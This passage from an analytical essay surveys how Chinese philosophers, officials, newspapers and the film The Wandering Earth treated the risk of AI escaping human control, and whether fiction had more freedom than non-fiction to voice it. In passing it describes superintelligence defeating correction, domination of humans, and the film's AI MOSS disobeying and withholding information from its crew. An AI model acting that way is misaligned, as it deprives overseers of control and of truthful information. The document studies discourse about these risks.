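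Zhao's final proposal is a new world order based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". Ding does not give the reasoning, but one argument for it would be that rival states have a motive to skip safeguards that slow them down. Even so, a world government would not be enough. In *The Wandering Earth 2*, the officials of a world government still hand more and more work to the machines because time is running out.

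Ding does not name the Chinese publication in which the essay appeared, so it is unclear whether it reached mainly specialists or a national audience. He had never heard of Zhao before a friend sent him the essay, but a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding published the translation partly to refute the belief that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics.

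Zhao's later career gives no sign that the subject harmed him. In 2022 the Commercial Press, a state-owned publisher in Beijing, published his short book on AI. In a review of the book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou called the philosophy of AI one of the most popular topics of recent years. An English collection of Zhao's essays includes one on near-term and long-term concerns about AI, in the part headed "Before ChatGPT". Fudan University (2026) printed his endorsement of a new book on superintelligence. In the endorsement, he warned that every proposed response might fail. The university still listed him as a member of the academy.

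Zhao published a book on the topic with a state press four years later, so he probably wasn't in serious trouble over it. His remedy may have helped. He answers a global danger with a Chinese idea of world order, which a commentator on *The Wandering Earth 2* equated with one of Xi Jinping's slogans. We could learn more from his essay about the limits on what scholars can say if he had asked for public oversight of Chinese laboratories instead.

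### What other Chinese authors wrote

Several Chinese authors took up the question in these years, often with a reassuring answer. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016), an article in the academic edition of People's Forum, a magazine from the publisher of People's Daily, argues that machines will not escape control under present conditions. It says that people who insist on the word 失控 ("loss of control") should use it to mean the kind of failure that can happen to aircraft, high-speed trains, dams or nuclear power. It also argues that AlphaGo "learns" only metaphorically and remains a tool.

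According to the same article, the more serious problem is that a small number of people could use technology to damage others' freedom and dignity more easily and covertly. In a one-party state, this claim is more politically sensitive than a warning about AI escaping human control. A Party-linked magazine published it, which makes it less likely that the magazine's editors would have rejected a warning about superintelligence as too political.

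A month before Hawking's speech, a panel at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual meeting of political and business leaders in southern China, discussed what life might be like in 2045. The panelists included Hao Jingfang, a Hugo-winning science fiction author, and executives from Microsoft and Tencent. The summary in 博鳌亚洲论坛's *2045 请回答* (2017) concludes that AI is unlikely to gain self-awareness or emotions and will not become a true living thing. This is only partly reassuring, because a program could defeat attempts to correct it without feeling anything.

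On 19 July, the day before the State Council released its AI plan, 文汇报 (2017), a state-run Shanghai newspaper, printed an engineer's question about the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had told a Beijing audience that inorganic beings would gradually bring organic humans to an end. Yu Hai, a scholar at a discussion the newspaper had organised, replied that this could happen only if machines had consciousness. He did not think they could understand why people love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and he trusted future humans not to let their own creation destroy them. The newspaper's report of the main discussion ran under a headline calling for a sprint in original research, with ethical brakes applied along the way.

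Yu's argument has the same weakness as the Boao summary, because an AI like MOSS could lock a door without being able to appreciate literature. But the newspaper let an ordinary reader raise the possibility of humanity's end, and it printed a reply to him.

The warning closest in date to the first film comes from Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University. In the opening paragraph of *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019), he writes that further advances could produce a superintelligence far beyond humans, with the added risk that it will dominate, enslave or even destroy them. He then argues for optimism, because people increase their own intellectual powers as they invent and improve AI. He thinks they should now promote their own evolution deliberately. His argument works only if people improve about as fast as the machines. In 2026 Liu Cixin rejected that premise, comparing AI to a train that passes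 before anyone can climb aboard.

The Marxist answer places the danger in society rather than in machines. In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* (Artificial Intelligence: Ruling Humans or Serving Them?), Yuan Wei argues that AI's benefits and risks depend on how people use it. That use depends in turn on the mode of production, meaning who owns the means of production and for what purpose they run them. This argument is of little help in understanding a machine that has already escaped its owners' control. It is more useful for explaining how such a machine might come about, since owners in fierce competition have less time for safety.

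Some scientists welcomed the prospect that Hawking feared. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes one who hoped a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity and would let people join a grander evolution. He admitted the new arrivals could be angels or devils and that he might be too optimistic.

The reassuring pieces suggest a narrower version of the claim about fiction, in which editors let people discuss an AI takeover but preferred them to conclude that it would not happen. Han's article fits, because he states the danger and then calls for optimism. Hawking, Zhao and Liu Cixin fit less well. Liu told investors in 2018 that AI's control of humans had perhaps already begun. The sceptics may also have believed what they wrote, since scepticism was reasonable when the only AI programs to look at were narrow ones such as AlphaGo.

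### MOSS and military command

*In "The Wandering Earth" Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?* would be the most direct link between the film and the non-fiction warnings. Its Chinese original, author, outlet and date are unidentified, so the English title is the only usable evidence.

The title does not show whether the author thinks MOSS really defected, what kind of rebellion the proposed early warning would detect, or how the warning would work.

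The outlet would matter a great deal. An article in a military newspaper would show that the armed forces let their own writers discuss disobedient machines in public, while a private blog post would show little more than one person's interest.

Official military writing on AI is more reassuring. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes how the People's Liberation Army Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, repeatedly says that machines may sort data and draft options but the human commander keeps final authority. That rule does not help the commander notice that a machine has stopped obeying, or that it has withheld information he needs to decide, as MOSS does with its crew. An early warning system would address this problem.

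### Permission, reach and use

The table sets the three fullest non-fiction warnings beside the 2019 film. "None known" means only that no report of a restriction has surfaced.

| Work | How it presents the danger | Restriction | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking's speech, 2017 | States that superintelligence could escape control | None known | Thousands at the conference, plus online readers |
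| Zhao's essay, translated 2018 | States that superintelligence threatens human existence | None known | Unknown, probably small |
| Han's article, 2019 | States the danger, then argues for optimism | None known | Probably mostly academics |
| *The Wandering Earth*, 2019 | Shows a computer that abandons the Earth under orders | Passed full state review | About 100 million tickets |

Fiction had no visible advantage in getting permission. The non-fiction works described the danger more plainly than the film did, and the film had to pass the stricter approval procedure. Zhao and Han also wrote after the State Council's 2017 call for "public opinion guidance" on AI, so that instruction did not stop them. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that fiction had more freedom than non-fiction to give this warning. But three works cannot show that nobody met resistance, because an editor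 who rejected an engineer's warning in 2018 would have left no public trace.

The film reached far more people than Han's article. Within two weeks it had over 900,000 reviews on Douban, according to China Film Insider's *‘The Wandering Earth’ Became the 2nd High-grossing Film of All Time*. If 10,000 people read the article, a generous guess for academic philosophy, the film sold about 10,000 tickets for each of Han's readers. But most of the film's audience bought tickets for a rescue story, whereas Han raises the risk of enslavement in his first paragraph.

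The two kinds of work were also useful for different things. Hawking told engineers which of their tools were inadequate and asked them to look for better ones, which researchers could have started doing immediately. In the film, the hero solves the problem with a bottle of vodka, and nobody could design a safeguard from that.

A film can supply an example that everybody recognises, which was valuable because the vocabulary was so loose. The People's Forum article used 失控 for trains and dams as well as AI, and in 2025 Tsinghua CISS still found no settled definition of the term as applied to AI. Anyone who mentions MOSS can skip the definition, and the article on command systems seems to have done so.

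Before the sequel, MOSS was a poor illustration of Hawking's superintelligence, which disobeys people, because MOSS was still obedient. Some examples also came from outside Chinese film, as Hawking used HAL and Xu Yingjin took his examples from American and Japanese productions.

### Whether essays escaped notice because few people read them

Someone who still believes that fiction had special freedom could reply that officials may tolerate an idea in an academic journal but suppress it once millions of people start to worry. In that case, we couldn't infer from Zhao's and Han's freedom what a popular newspaper could print.

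The reply is somewhat persuasive. Jessica Imbach similarly attributed science fiction's early freedom to how few people read it. But a major conference backed Hawking's speech, a state broadcaster reported it, and a popular portal published it for people who came to read about games. *文汇报* is a newspaper for general readers.

The argument also creates a problem for the claim it is meant to save. If officials grew stricter as audiences grew, the film should have had the most trouble, because it had by far the largest audience, but it won their highest awards. A defender would then have to say that officials trusted the public with a frightening idea in a story but not in a factual warning. That is possible, since viewers can set a story aside as fiction, while a factual warning may lead them to demand that somebody stop building the machines.

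The best evidence for that view would be a case between 2014 and 2022 in which editors or officials suppressed a Chinese scientist's warning, written in Chinese for a popular audience, about China's own AI companies. None of the cases here fits that description. Hawking reached a popular audience, but he was a foreigner talking about humanity in general. Zhao and Han, who were Chinese, wrote as philosophers. A Chinese campaign to halt AI research would not be a clear test either, because the authorities might well have stopped it for organising people, whatever it said about AI.
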